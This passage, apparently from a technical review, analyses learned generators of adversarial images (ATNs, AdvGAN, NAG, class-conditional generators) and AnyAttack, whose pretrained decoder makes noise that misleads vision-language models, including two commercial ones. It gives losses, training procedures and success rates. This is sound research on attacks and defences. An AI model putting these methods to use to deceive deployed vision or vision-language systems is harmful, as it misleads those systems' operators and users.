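Reranking mostly worked too. The original class came second in 91.7 to 97.5 per cent of successful attacks, and the classifier's other leading classes moved by about one place on average. Baluja and Fischer then also gave the generator the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer for the clean image. This barely changed the fully connected generator's success rate, but it raised by about three percentage points the share of its successes in which the original class came second. The extra input also removes one of the method's main advantages, because the attacker must first run every new image through the classifier.

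Failures cluster on certain images. When Baluja and Fischer put 1,000 digits through all ten ATNs of the third architecture, with β at 0.005, all ten succeeded on 283 of them. The average success rate was 82.5 per cent, so if failures had been independent, all ten would have succeeded on fewer than 180. This clustering would be expected if a single β is too high for the difficult images.

They also applied the ten ATNs one after another, each to the output of the one before. All ten now succeeded on 741 of the 1,000 digits. But each network faded the original digit a little further, and by the ninth most of the images were unrecognisable, so this isn't a stronger attack in any useful sense.

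### Transfer to other models

The MNIST generators learned the weaknesses of one particular classifier. Baluja and Fischer tested their output on four other classifiers and then retrained a generator against three of the five at once, adding up what it had to achieve on each. These are the shares of images assigned to the target digit:

| Classifier | Trained against the primary one only, β = 0.005 | Trained against three, β = 0.010 | Trained against three, β = 0.005 |
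|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 82.5% | 89.9% (in training) | 93.6% (in training) |
| Same architecture, different starting weights | 15.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| Alternative 1 | 16.1% | 83.9% (in training) | 88.1% (in training) |
| Alternative 2 | 7.7% | 78.7% (in training) | 82.7% (in training) |
| Alternative 3 | 28.9% | 70.2% | 64.1% |

Classifiers with the same architecture as the primary classifier were not especially vulnerable to the attack. Training the ATN against three classifiers more than doubled its success rate on each of the two classifiers left out of training, though both rates stayed below those on the three used in training.

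The two columns may describe different networks. The paper attributes the first to the second generator architecture, the one it retrained, but 82.5 per cent is the third architecture's success rate, and the second scored 77.7. Training against three classifiers also combines three output losses with one input loss, which reduces the relative weight on distance from the original input. That may be why the retrained generator did better even on the primary classifier. It probably does not explain the better transfer, because lowering β from 0.010 to 0.005 also reduces that weight, and this lowered success on both unseen classifiers.

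Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, reran the ATN on ImageNet, rescaling every perturbation to the same L2 norm, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 10 brightness levels per value. ATNs trained against VGG-16 reached the target class on 88.18 per cent of images, so the method does work with a limit on perturbation size. The same ATNs reached it on 55.68 per cent of images when tested on VGG-19, a closely related model, but on only 0.15 per cent when tested on ResNet-152, which has a different architecture. That is barely above the 0.1 per cent expected from picking one of the 1,000 classes at random. ATNs trained against ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16 reached the target class on 0.07 per cent of images.

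Transfer was much better on CIFAR-10, where ATNs trained against VGG-16 made a ResNet predict the target class for 69.85 per cent of images. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a particular wrong class is harder to reach among a thousand than among ten. An ATN's output loss may also matter, because it involves only the final probabilities. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that targeted attacks transfer better when they manipulate a surrogate's intermediate representations than when they manipulate its final outputs.

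Han and colleagues were more concerned that ATNs need a separate generator for each target class. At their settings, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 7.84 billion parameters and 120 million training iterations. Their own generator takes the target class as a second input, so a single network of 8.55 to 10.74 million parameters covers every class after 280,000 iterations. When tested on the model it was trained against, it made that model predict a randomly chosen target class for more than 98 per cent of images.

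### Twenty generators on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, one of the best classifiers of the time, with a top-1 error rate of 19.9 per cent. They chose four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. They trained five generator designs for each target, or 20 generators in all. Three designs redrew the image and two produced a perturbation. One architecture, Base-Deconv, was used in both forms. It reuses the classifier's first few layers, initialized with their trained weights.

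Training was short. Each generator had 6,400 steps with 20 images per step, or 128,000 images, about a tenth of the training set. Baluja and Fischer then measured success on 1,000 images from the validation set:

| Form and architecture | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn, Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redrawn, Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
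| Redrawn, Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Perturbation, Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation, Conv-FC | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

Baluja and Fischer concluded that redrawing works better. The only direct comparison is for Base-Deconv, where the architecture is the same in both rows, and there redrawing does better on all four targets. The results across architectures are less clear. Excluding volcano, Conv-FC averages 81 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the two weaker redrawing networks.

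The two failures on volcano are odd, because Baluja and Fischer had used that class to choose the learning rate, α and β for all 20 generators. The chosen settings may have suited the networks that redraw the image but not those that perturb it. More searching might have found settings that worked for the perturbation networks, in which case they can do better than the table shows.

The perturbation networks left most of the image intact and concentrated their changes near its edges or corners. The redrawing networks changed much wider areas and lost fine detail, partly because they shrink the image and enlarge it again. Two of the redrawing networks left checkerboard patterns, a common side effect of the enlarging layers, called deconvolutions. Resize-Conv avoided these patterns but produced very smooth images. The two forms had no common limit on the size of their changes, so some of the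 redrawing networks' advantage may come simply from making larger changes.

Baluja and Fischer noticed that the loss of detail affects where a redrawing network puts its changes. The network cannot reproduce sharp edges exactly, so the input loss is always high around them, and altering those areas adds little to it. In a picture of a dog, for example, many of the networks barely changed the sky but made substantial changes around the edges of the dog's face.

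### How diverse the output is

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Baluja and Fischer claim "exceptional diversity of output", in contrast to earlier attacks, which they describe as adding similar-looking noise to every image. Their evidence is a set of pictures chosen at random from the successful attacks for each target class. In one, a network added orange dots to a dog's face, which made the classifier label the image "volcano". In another, a network darkened the lines on the tarmac beneath a space shuttle, which made the classifier label it "zebra".

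The pictures vary in clean image, target class and architecture all at once, so readers cannot tell from them which of these produced the variety. The paper does not measure diversity numerically, which might have settled the question. "Diverse" could mean at least three things here, and the evidence for each differs.

There is good evidence that different generators produce different kinds of adversarial examples. Networks with different architectures changed similar images in visibly different ways, even for the same target. Redrawing networks altered textures across the image, while Conv-FC, trained with soccer ball as the target class, added a ghostly piece of a ball in the lower left corner.

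How much a generator's changes vary from image to image depends on the type of generator. The redrawing networks adapted their changes to each image. Some of that variation must be reconstruction error, since blurred edges fall in different places in different pictures. Comparing each ATN with the same network trained as an ordinary autoencoder would have shown how much. Baluja and Fischer report that both perturbation networks learned to "mostly ignore the input" and add nearly the same pattern to every image, which is in effect a universal perturbation.

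The toy model shows why a network can still be producing a fixed perturbation when training ends. For target C, adding (0, 1.10) to any input in A's region with x2 between 0 and 1 takes it across the boundary. An input at (0, 0.8) needs a rise of only 0.30 to reach x2 = 1.10, so the fixed perturbation is more than three times larger than necessary there, and the excess is part of the amortisation gap. But a constant is easy to learn, and 6,400 steps may not have been enough to learn anything better. A redrawing network cannot ignore the input in this way, because it has to reproduce it. According to Baluja and Fischer, the patterns also appear in corners because changes there are less likely to disturb the classifier's other leading answers, which keeps the output loss low.

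An ATN has no random component, so it always returns the same output for a given image. Getting a different adversarial example for the same image and target requires training another generator, whereas PGD needs only a new random starting point. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator to produce many different universal perturbations for one classifier. It contrasts this with an earlier transforming network, apparently the ATN, which it describes as not aiming to model a distribution.

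Even so, others repeated the claim. The survey *Adversarial Examples* lists diverse output among the ATN's strengths, and Wiyatno and colleagues attribute the diversity to the expressive power of neural networks. Baluja and Fischer may have become more cautious about it. The abstract of their conference version, *Learning to Attack* (2018), does not mention diversity and instead emphasizes that the attacker can control the type of mistake.

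Later generators have also produced uniform patterns. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined two generators trained to make a surrogate's internal representation of the altered image as different as possible from that of the clean one. Both added nearly identical circular textures to every image. In the surrogate, a VGG-16, they found that one of these attacks strongly disrupted a single channel of the chosen layer and left 424 of the 512 channels largely unaffected.

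To fix this, they briefly trained a separate generator for each of the 512 channels, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best. On 16 convolutional models, the best single generator changed the predicted label on 84.0 per cent of images. Trying ten generators on each image and counting any success raised this to 93.9 per cent, and trying all 40 raised it to 96.2. On seven transformer models, which are built differently from the surrogate, the figures were 25.0, 44.9 and 53.5 per cent. Extra attempts helped because the generators failed on partly different images, even though each one had learned its own fixed patterns.

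## Generators trained for realism, variety and transfer: AdvGAN and its successors

An Adversarial Transformation Network learns to change the classifier's answer while keeping its output close to the clean image. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) added a third aim, making images that a second network could not tell from clean ones. They called the attack AdvGAN, after the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other to produce realistic images. The "adversarial" in that name refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

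### The three losses in AdvGAN

AdvGAN's generator G outputs a perturbation, so the adversarial example is x + G(x). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is clean. Training combines three losses, each an average over the training images:

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

- L_adv is the attack loss. The experiments use the Carlini-Wagner margin for a target class, with the confidence parameter κ at zero.
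- L_GAN is ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(x + G(x))). Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it. (Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version, which trains more stably.)
- L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), in the L2 norm. It stays at zero until the perturbation is longer than c.

The ATN's input loss penalises any change, whereas the hinge penalises only perturbations longer than c. In the toy model with c = 1.5, ignoring the discriminator, reaching C takes a perturbation of length 1, so the hinge is zero whatever the value of β. For target B, each unit of x1 beyond 1.5 adds β to the loss and reduces the margin by 0.5, so the generator reaches the boundary at 2 only if β is below 0.5.

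On MNIST, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Xiao and colleagues measured 86.2 per cent success with the attack loss and a plain L2 penalty, which is close to the ATN's objective. Success rose to 91.1 per cent with the hinge and 98.3 per cent with the full AdvGAN loss. The last gain is surprising because the discriminator places another constraint on the generator. The discriminator may push the changes onto the strokes of the digit, where they affect the classifier most.

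To test realism, the researchers attacked Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of 0.01 and a random target for each image. Every attack succeeded. They then showed workers pairs of clean and altered images for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the altered image 49.4 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Other attacks might have done as well with such a small budget, but the study did not include any for comparison.

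### Copying a closed model

Training needs gradients from the classifier. When the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, AdvGAN trains against a distilled copy, a surrogate that learns to reproduce the target's outputs. Static distillation trains the copy once, on clean images. Dynamic distillation alternates between two steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
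2. Send the new adversarial examples to the target, and train the copy to match its answers on them and on the clean images.

A copy that agrees with the target on clean images may disagree on altered ones, which it has never received in training. The second step corrects it on exactly the inputs that the generator now produces. These are the success rates against the target:

| Target | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
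|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static copy did best against model C, probably because the two shared an architecture. This attack still depends on transferability in the usual sense, since the examples come from one model and must fool another, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not. The attacker does, however, keep adjusting the surrogate until the examples fool the other model.

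### AdvGAN against defended models

Xiao and colleagues also report that AdvGAN beats other attacks "under state-of-the-art defenses". In most of these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. Each attack made its examples against an ordinary model, and the researchers then gave them to an adversarially trained version. The results for models trained on iterated attacks were:

| Model | One sign step | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
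|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% |

AdvGAN did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and defence tested, all except model B in this table. But all the attack success rates are low, which means adversarial training stops most examples made for another model.

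A harder test is the public challenge built around the PGD-trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, in which entrants try to lower the model's accuracy as far as possible. AdvGAN trained directly against the defended model lowered its accuracy to 88.93 per cent, compared with 93.66 for PGD. The version trained on a distilled copy lowered it to 92.76. These figures are sometimes mistaken for success rates, but even the stronger version of AdvGAN failed on almost nine images in ten. Mądry and colleagues had reached 89.3 per cent by giving PGD 100 steps and 20 restarts, so on this model one pass through a trained generator was about as strong as a long search.

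### Why adding noise is not enough

An ordinary GAN generates images from random numbers, but AdvGAN's generator, like an ATN, has no random component. It produces only one adversarial example for each clean image, so an attacker whose first attempt fails can't use it to generate another for the same image.

Feeding the generator random numbers z along with the image does not, on its own, make its perturbations vary. For a given image, the generator's loss is the average of the attack loss over all values of z, and an average is never lower than its smallest term. A generator that ignores z and always outputs the perturbation with the lowest attack loss therefore does at least as well as one that varies its output.

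The perturbations also vary little between images, as with the ATNs that output perturbations. One pattern that fools most of the training set already achieves most of the possible reduction in average loss, so adapting it to each image lowers the loss only a little more.

### A loss that rewards difference

*NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation), by Mopuri and colleagues, solves the first problem by rewarding the generator for variety. The generator takes ten random numbers, each between −1 and 1, and outputs a perturbation of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. It does not take an image, so each draw produces a universal perturbation, and the method does not aim to vary perturbations between images. The classifier under attack, with its weights fixed, replaces the discriminator.

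The loss has two terms:

L = −ln(1 − q) − λ × distance(f(x + δ), f(x + δ'))

Here q is the probability that the altered image still gets its original label, so the first term falls as the attack succeeds. To compute the second term, the algorithm makes a batch of perturbations, shuffles them and adds a different one, δ', to the same image. It then uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, to compare the classifier's lists of probabilities for the two altered images. The generator lowers its loss by increasing this distance.

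The toy model at (0, 0), with an L-infinity budget of 3, illustrates the effect of λ. The perturbation (3, 3) leads deep into C and has a first term of 0.0003. The perturbation (3, −3) leads into B and has a first term of 0.474. The distance between the two resulting lists of probabilities is almost exactly 1. A generator that always outputs (3, 3) has a total loss of 0.0003. A generator that outputs each perturbation half the time has an average first term of 0.237, and half of its pairs differ, so its total loss is 0.237 − 0.5λ. When λ is 1, this total is −0.263, which is lower than 0.0003, so training favors variety. When λ is 0.1, the total is 0.187, so training favors always outputting (3, 3).

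Mopuri and colleagues found the same trade-off on ResNet-50. Fooling rate means the share of images whose predicted label changes, and the last column counts how many labels it takes to cover 95 per cent of the classifier's answers on altered images:

| Weight on difference (λ) | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

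They used λ = 1 elsewhere. On another ImageNet classifier, VGG-F, NAG's perturbations needed 257 labels, compared with 173 for an earlier method that computes one universal perturbation at a time. Rerunning such earlier methods with a different starting point or image order gave nearly the same perturbation each time. NAG's perturbations also changed smoothly as the researchers moved from one set of random numbers to another, and the perturbations in between still fooled the classifier, so the generator had not just memorised a few patterns.

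### How to measure diversity

Counting labels measures the variety of perturbations only indirectly, because a single fixed perturbation can push different images into many classes, and ten quite different perturbations can all push them into the same few. NAG's count is averaged over ten perturbations, so it mixes variety between images with variety between perturbations. The validation set has 1,000 equally common classes, so a perfect classifier would need 950 labels to cover 95 per cent of the unaltered images. Even a count of 348 therefore means that the attack produces some wrong labels far more often than others.

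One could instead measure diversity by the angle between perturbations, as Mądry and colleagues did for PGD. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, so an angle near 90 degrees rules out a repeated pattern but shows little more about diversity.

A more practical measure is how much each extra attempt raises the success rate. Nakka and Alahi trained generators that each target a different channel of a VGG-16. On 18 hybrid models, which mix convolutions with transformer components or are designed for efficiency, they report that the first generator fooled 53.6 per cent of images, ten fooled 74.1 per cent between them and forty fooled 79.1 per cent. If each of the nine generators after the first had been only half as effective as the first, and failures had been independent, ten would have fooled about 97 per cent. The reported figure is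 lower because the patterns, though they look very different, mostly fail on the same images.

### How direction methods get variety

PGD gets its variety between attempts from random restarts, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, describe as drawing samples from a distribution that nobody has written down. Their own attack makes that distribution explicit by adding noise to the gradient steps (a procedure called Langevin dynamics). After enough steps, the chance of ending at a point x' is proportional to

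exp(c₂ L(x', y)) × exp(−c₁ ‖x' − x‖²)

The first factor favours points with a high loss and the second favours points near the clean input. No network has to learn this distribution, but each sample takes a new run of many steps.

Random starts change the pixels at random, and the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. The logits at the starting points can therefore be similar, and the attack may follow similar routes from all of them. With output-diversified starts, the attacker instead chooses the direction by its effect on the model's output. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and begins the attack from there.

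In the toy model, about one time in eighteen, ten random starts all failed to escape the trap that the DLR loss creates at an L-infinity budget of 1.5. If the weights drawn are 0.9 for B and −0.5 for C, the gradient of the weighted sum is 0.9 × (0.5, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 4) = (0.45, −2), so repeated sign steps lead to the corner (1.5, −1.5), inside the trap. But half of all draws give C a positive weight, and sign steps then lead to a corner with x2 = 1.5, where the model already classifies the input as C. Ten starts chosen this way would all fail about one time in a thousand. The gain will be smaller in a model with more classes, where few draws favour the right one.

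### Two training losses for transfer

Variety gives an attacker more attempts at an unknown model. Other researchers have tried to make the single attempt transfer better by changing the loss that trains the generator. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, apply cross-entropy to the change in the logits instead of the logits themselves:

relativistic loss = cross-entropy of z(x') − z(x), for the correct label y

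At the clean input all the differences are zero, so softmax gives every class the same probability, however confident the classifier was. In the toy model each class gets a third, and the input gradient at (0, 0) is

1/3 × (0.5, 0) + 1/3 × (0, 4) = (0.167, 1.333)

With plain cross-entropy, the gradient was (0.133, 0.053). A straight step along the new gradient enters C at (0.125, 1) after a distance of 1.01, while a step along the old one entered B after 2.15. The relativistic loss does not always lead to the nearest boundary. If C's logit were 4 x2 − 40, the gradient would be unchanged, but the same step would have to travel ten units to reach C.

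Naseer and colleagues attribute the benefit of the relativistic loss to larger gradients. That is probably not the whole reason, because Adam, the optimiser they used, adjusts its steps to compensate for the typical size of recent gradients. A more important reason may be that the relativistic loss gives every image a substantial weight, whereas under plain cross-entropy, images that the classifier is very confident about contribute almost nothing at first.

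The generators were trained on paintings, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and tested on ImageNet photographs. Switching to the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 79.21 to 86.95 per cent on VGG-16.

"Cross-domain" covers two situations here. In the first, only the training images come from another domain, which does little harm to the attack. At a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled that model on 99.58 per cent of photographs and VGG-19 on 98.97 per cent, but ResNet-152 on only 47.90 per cent. In the second, the surrogate model also comes from another domain, and fooling the target is far harder. A generator trained on chest X-rays against a pneumonia detector fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 22.00 per cent of photographs, compared with 18.06 per cent for Gaussian noise.

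Training the generator for longer made its attacks more effective against ordinary classifiers but less effective against adversarially trained ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when attacking the latter. Smoothing the output of a generator trained on paintings against Inception v3 raised the fooling rate on one adversarially trained model from 64.8 to 75.9 per cent, but lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9 to 93.6 per cent.

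The other loss ignores the classifier's answer. A method known as LTP, from 2021, trains the generator to maximise

‖f_l(x') − f_l(x)‖²

where f_l(x) is the list of activations in a middle layer l of the surrogate. The reasoning is that networks with different architectures, or even different tasks, have similar middle layers, while the final layer is tied to one set of classes. The loss needs no labels. The attacker does have to find a suitable layer, and may need another model to test the choices on.

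Nakka and Alahi compared generators trained against a VGG-16 with these losses, at a budget of 10/255. On 16 convolutional classifiers, plain cross-entropy fooled 59.2 per cent of images on average, the relativistic loss 60.9 and the middle-layer loss 71.5. On seven transformers the figures were 16.0, 17.9 and 15.5, so the middle-layer loss no longer had an advantage on models built very differently from the surrogate. On nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, the generators lowered accuracy from 90.81 per cent to 69.78, 70.67 and 50.06 per cent respectively, so the relativistic loss gave no benefit across domains. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Nakka and Alahi trained the plain cross-entropy generator themselves and took the others from their authors.

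### One generator for many target classes

These losses train a generator to cause any misclassification. To cause a particular one, the usual approach was still to train a separate generator for each target class, as with ATNs. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes a generator of this kind trained on 1,300 images of the target class. The training objective is to make a fixed network's outputs for the altered images statistically similar to its outputs for the target-class images. The fixed network can be one trained without labels.

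Han and colleagues had already replaced the separate ATNs with one network that takes the target class as an input, but their attack was mainly white-box. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) designed such a network for transfer in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*. A small network turns the class into a list of numbers, and the generator attaches that list to every position in its internal representation of the image. The generator outputs the perturbation as ε tanh(...), which keeps it within the budget. Each training step draws random images and target classes and lowers the cross-entropy on those targets.

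With one surrogate, a single generator of this type made six ordinary ImageNet models predict the target class for an average of 51.1 per cent of images, and three adversarially trained models for an average of 36.4 per cent. These rates are 6.0 and 31.3 percentage points higher than those of separate relativistic generators for each class. They apparently come from a limited set of target classes, since a single generator becomes less effective as the number of classes grows. To cover all 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues divided them among 10 to 20 generators, and the average success rate on six models was 29.1 per cent.

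Training was harder when similar classes were grouped together, so they put similar classes in different groups, judging similarity by the weights of the classifier's last layer. They also found that the perturbations contain recognisable features of the target class. When they stretched a perturbation to the full brightness range and gave it to a classifier by itself, without a photograph, the classifier assigned it to the target class with high confidence.

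A class-conditional generator also offers some variety between attempts. It turns a given image into a different adversarial example for each target class, and the attacker can choose among them.

### Training classifiers on a generator's examples

A fast generator seems ideal for adversarial training, where the slow part is running PGD on every batch. Xiao and colleagues suggested using AdvGAN this way. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proposes speeding up training with a generator that learns a distribution of adversarial examples for each input.

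The difficulty is in what the classifier then learns to resist. PGD training aims to lower the right side below, whereas training against a generator g lowers only the left:

highest average of L(x + g(x), y) over g's weights ≤ average of [highest L(x + δ, y) over δ]

The difference between the two sides is the amortisation gap, averaged over the training set. A classifier can make the left side small and still be vulnerable to perturbations that the generator cannot produce. If the generator has collapsed to one pattern, the classifier can do this just by learning to ignore that pattern.

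*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) argues that PGD's examples vary too little from one training step to the next. It instead uses a generator with an extra loss term that encourages diverse attacks. The argument supports using varied training examples, but PGD with random starts can supply those too.

In direct comparisons, training against a generator has not been the better defense against white-box attacks. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), which trains a classifier against a generator, found that PGD training usually worked best against these attacks but was at a disadvantage in many black-box tests. According to the paper, PGD examples are especially hard to learn from, so a network of limited size loses accuracy on clean images when it is trained to resist them. A model trained on weaker examples keeps more of that accuracy, and black-box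 attacks are often weak enough for it to withstand.

Recent work has kept PGD training as the standard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the dominant defence. Zhang and colleagues use noisy gradient steps to generate varied training examples. They then weight each example in proportion to exp(−c₂ L), where L is its loss, so the most extreme examples count less. With c₂ = 1, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. They aim for resistance to most perturbations near an image, a weaker requirement than resistance to the worst one.

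Attempts to reduce the computation needed for PGD training also do not use a generator. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) runs PGD on only 20 to 30 per cent of each batch. On MNIST, under a 50-step PGD attack, the resulting models were 93.52 to 93.74 per cent accurate, compared with 93.86 per cent for full PGD training and 0.29 per cent for ordinary training.

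## A pretrained generator against vision-language models: AnyAttack

The generators described so far attack classifiers, which choose their answer from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a question, and answers in words, so an attacker has no list of wrong classes to choose from. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker specify the wrong answer with a second picture, the target image. If the target image shows a harbour, the attack succeeds when the model describes an altered photograph of a dog as if it showed that harbour. Unlike an ATN, which covers a single class, one trained network works for every target image.

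### Matching embeddings instead of labels

Most vision-language models first use an encoder network to turn the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The rest of the model works from this embedding. CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, was trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two embeddings align is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

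An attacker with a clean image x, a target image t and a surrogate encoder E can therefore try to solve

maximise cosine similarity of E(x + δ) and E(t) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the targeted fixed-budget problem with an embedding as the target instead of a label. AttackVLM, a direction method from 2023, solves it separately for each pair of images and relies on transfer to the model under attack.

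### Training the decoder

AnyAttack combines a CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed, with a decoder D that turns an embedding into noise of at most 16/255 per value. The adversarial example is

x' = x + D(E(t))

Pretraining needs no labels, because every image in a batch serves as a target:

1. The encoder embeds all n images in the batch.
2. The decoder turns each embedding into noise.
3. The algorithm shuffles the images and adds each noise to an unrelated one. It does this with five different shuffles, so each noise has to work on several photographs.
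4. The encoder embeds the altered images.
5. A loss compares these embeddings with those of the targets, and its gradient updates the decoder.

Let z_i be the embedding of target i, and a_j the embedding of the image altered with the noise for target j, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

L = −(1/n) × sum over i of ln [ exp(z_i · a_i / τ) / (sum over j of exp(z_i · a_j / τ)) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss with altered images in place of classes. For target i, the correct answer is the altered image that carries target i's noise, and the logits are the similarities divided by a temperature τ. Such a loss is called contrastive because minimizing it raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to all the others.

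The temperature falls from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. Suppose a target's similarity is 0.5 with its own altured image, and 0.45 and 0.1 with two others. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the two wrong images probabilities of 0.36 and 0.26, so both influence the gradient about equally. At 0.07, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.002, so training concentrates on the wrong image that is harder to tell from the right one.

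The contrastive loss also prevents the collapse seen in earlier generators. If the decoder produced the same noise for every target, the altered image would contain no information about the target, and the average loss could not fall below ln n, the loss from guessing. The noise therefore has to vary between targets, although nothing requires it to vary between clean images.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained the decoder for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. Each step used 600 images on each of three processors, so pretraining processed about 936 million images, compared with 128,000 for each ATN on ImageNet. The attacker has to do this pretraining before making any adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder on a smaller dataset for each task, in some versions with two additional image models as surrogates.

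### Results on open models

The researchers tested three tasks. In retrieval, a CLIP model matches images with captions, and the score is the average rate at which the altered image and the target's caption find each other among the top 1, 5 or 10 results. In classification, a model judges how a sentence relates to an image. In captioning, the CIDEr score measures how closely the model's description of the altered image resembles captions that people wrote for the target. Higher is better for the attacker throughout:

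| Task and model under attack | Best per-image attack | AnyAttack, one surrogate | AnyAttack, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.86 | 26.23 | 35.88 |
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.22 | 17.34 | 33.66 |
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 14.64 | 15.21 | 33.18 |
| Classification | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Captioning, InstructBLIP | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
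| Captioning, BLIP | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Captioning, MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

AnyAttack does best in every row when it uses three surrogates. With only one, SASD-WS beats it in all five rows outside retrieval. Much of AnyAttack's lead therefore comes from the extra surrogates, which a per-image attack could use too. The one-surrogate comparison is not quite even, because SASD-WS comes with a specially trained surrogate. AnyAttack beat SU, a per-image attack that used the same CLIP encoder, in six of the eight rows. SASD-WS and SU were both designed for classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues had to replace their losses.

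AttackVLM scored only about 1 per cent on retrieval, although one of its two versions matches a target image on the same encoder. Its perturbations may overfit to that encoder, as Kurakin and colleagues suspected of iterated attacks on classifiers. AnyAttack's noise has to work on many photographs, which may prevent some of this overfitting. If so, an amortisation gap on the surrogate can do little harm to transfer, or even improve it.

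On retrieval, decoders trained from scratch on the smaller dataset did significantly worse than pretrained ones. The test does not show whether the variety of the web images or the much longer training made the difference.

### The test on two commercial models

Zhang and colleagues also attacked two commercial models of the time, using 100 target images:

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
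|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, better version | 0% | 2% |
| SU, better version | 0% | 12% |
| SASD-WS, better version | 5% | 28% |
| AnyAttack, three surrogates | 31% | 38% |

The researchers gave the model the altered image and a text describing the target, and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. They counted either of the first two answers as success. This scoring was generous, because a model could call the text partially relevant over a vague resemblance, without describing the target unprompted. AttackVLM's scores near zero suggest that the models seldom gave these answers by accident. The test is reasonable evidence that AnyAttack beat the other methods, but weaker evidence that a third of its images would make a model describe the wrong scene.

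### A mapping from target images to noise

In the formula x' = x + D(E(t)), the decoder D receives only the encoded target image E(t), not the clean image x. For a fixed target, AnyAttack adds the same noise to every clean image, so it learns a mapping from target images to universal perturbations. NAG generates universal perturbations from random numbers instead.

AnyAttack belongs with the learned generators because a trained network produces the perturbation in one forward pass. But "a mapping from clean to adversarial inputs" describes it only loosely. Once the attacker has chosen a target, the mapping adds the same perturbation to every clean input, and the network has learned only how to choose that perturbation. A better definition of learned generators would require training to fix the rule for producing perturbations, but would let the rule take the clean input, a target, random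 numbers or some combination.

If a given noise shifted every image's embedding by the same amount, a fixed noise could add the target's features, but it could not cancel whatever distinguishes one clean image from the average. Suppose two clean images have embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the target's is (0, 4). The fixed shift with the smallest average squared error is (−2, 4), which takes the images to (−1, 4) and (1, 4), each one unit from the target. A per-image attack with enough budget can shift the first embedding by (−1, 4) and the second by (−3, 4), so that both match the target exactly.

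In return, the attacker can compute the noise for a target once and add it to any number of photographs. The noise depends only on the target image, so repeating the attack on the same pair gives the same result, although a different target picture of the same subject would give different noise.

### M-Attack, a per-image rival

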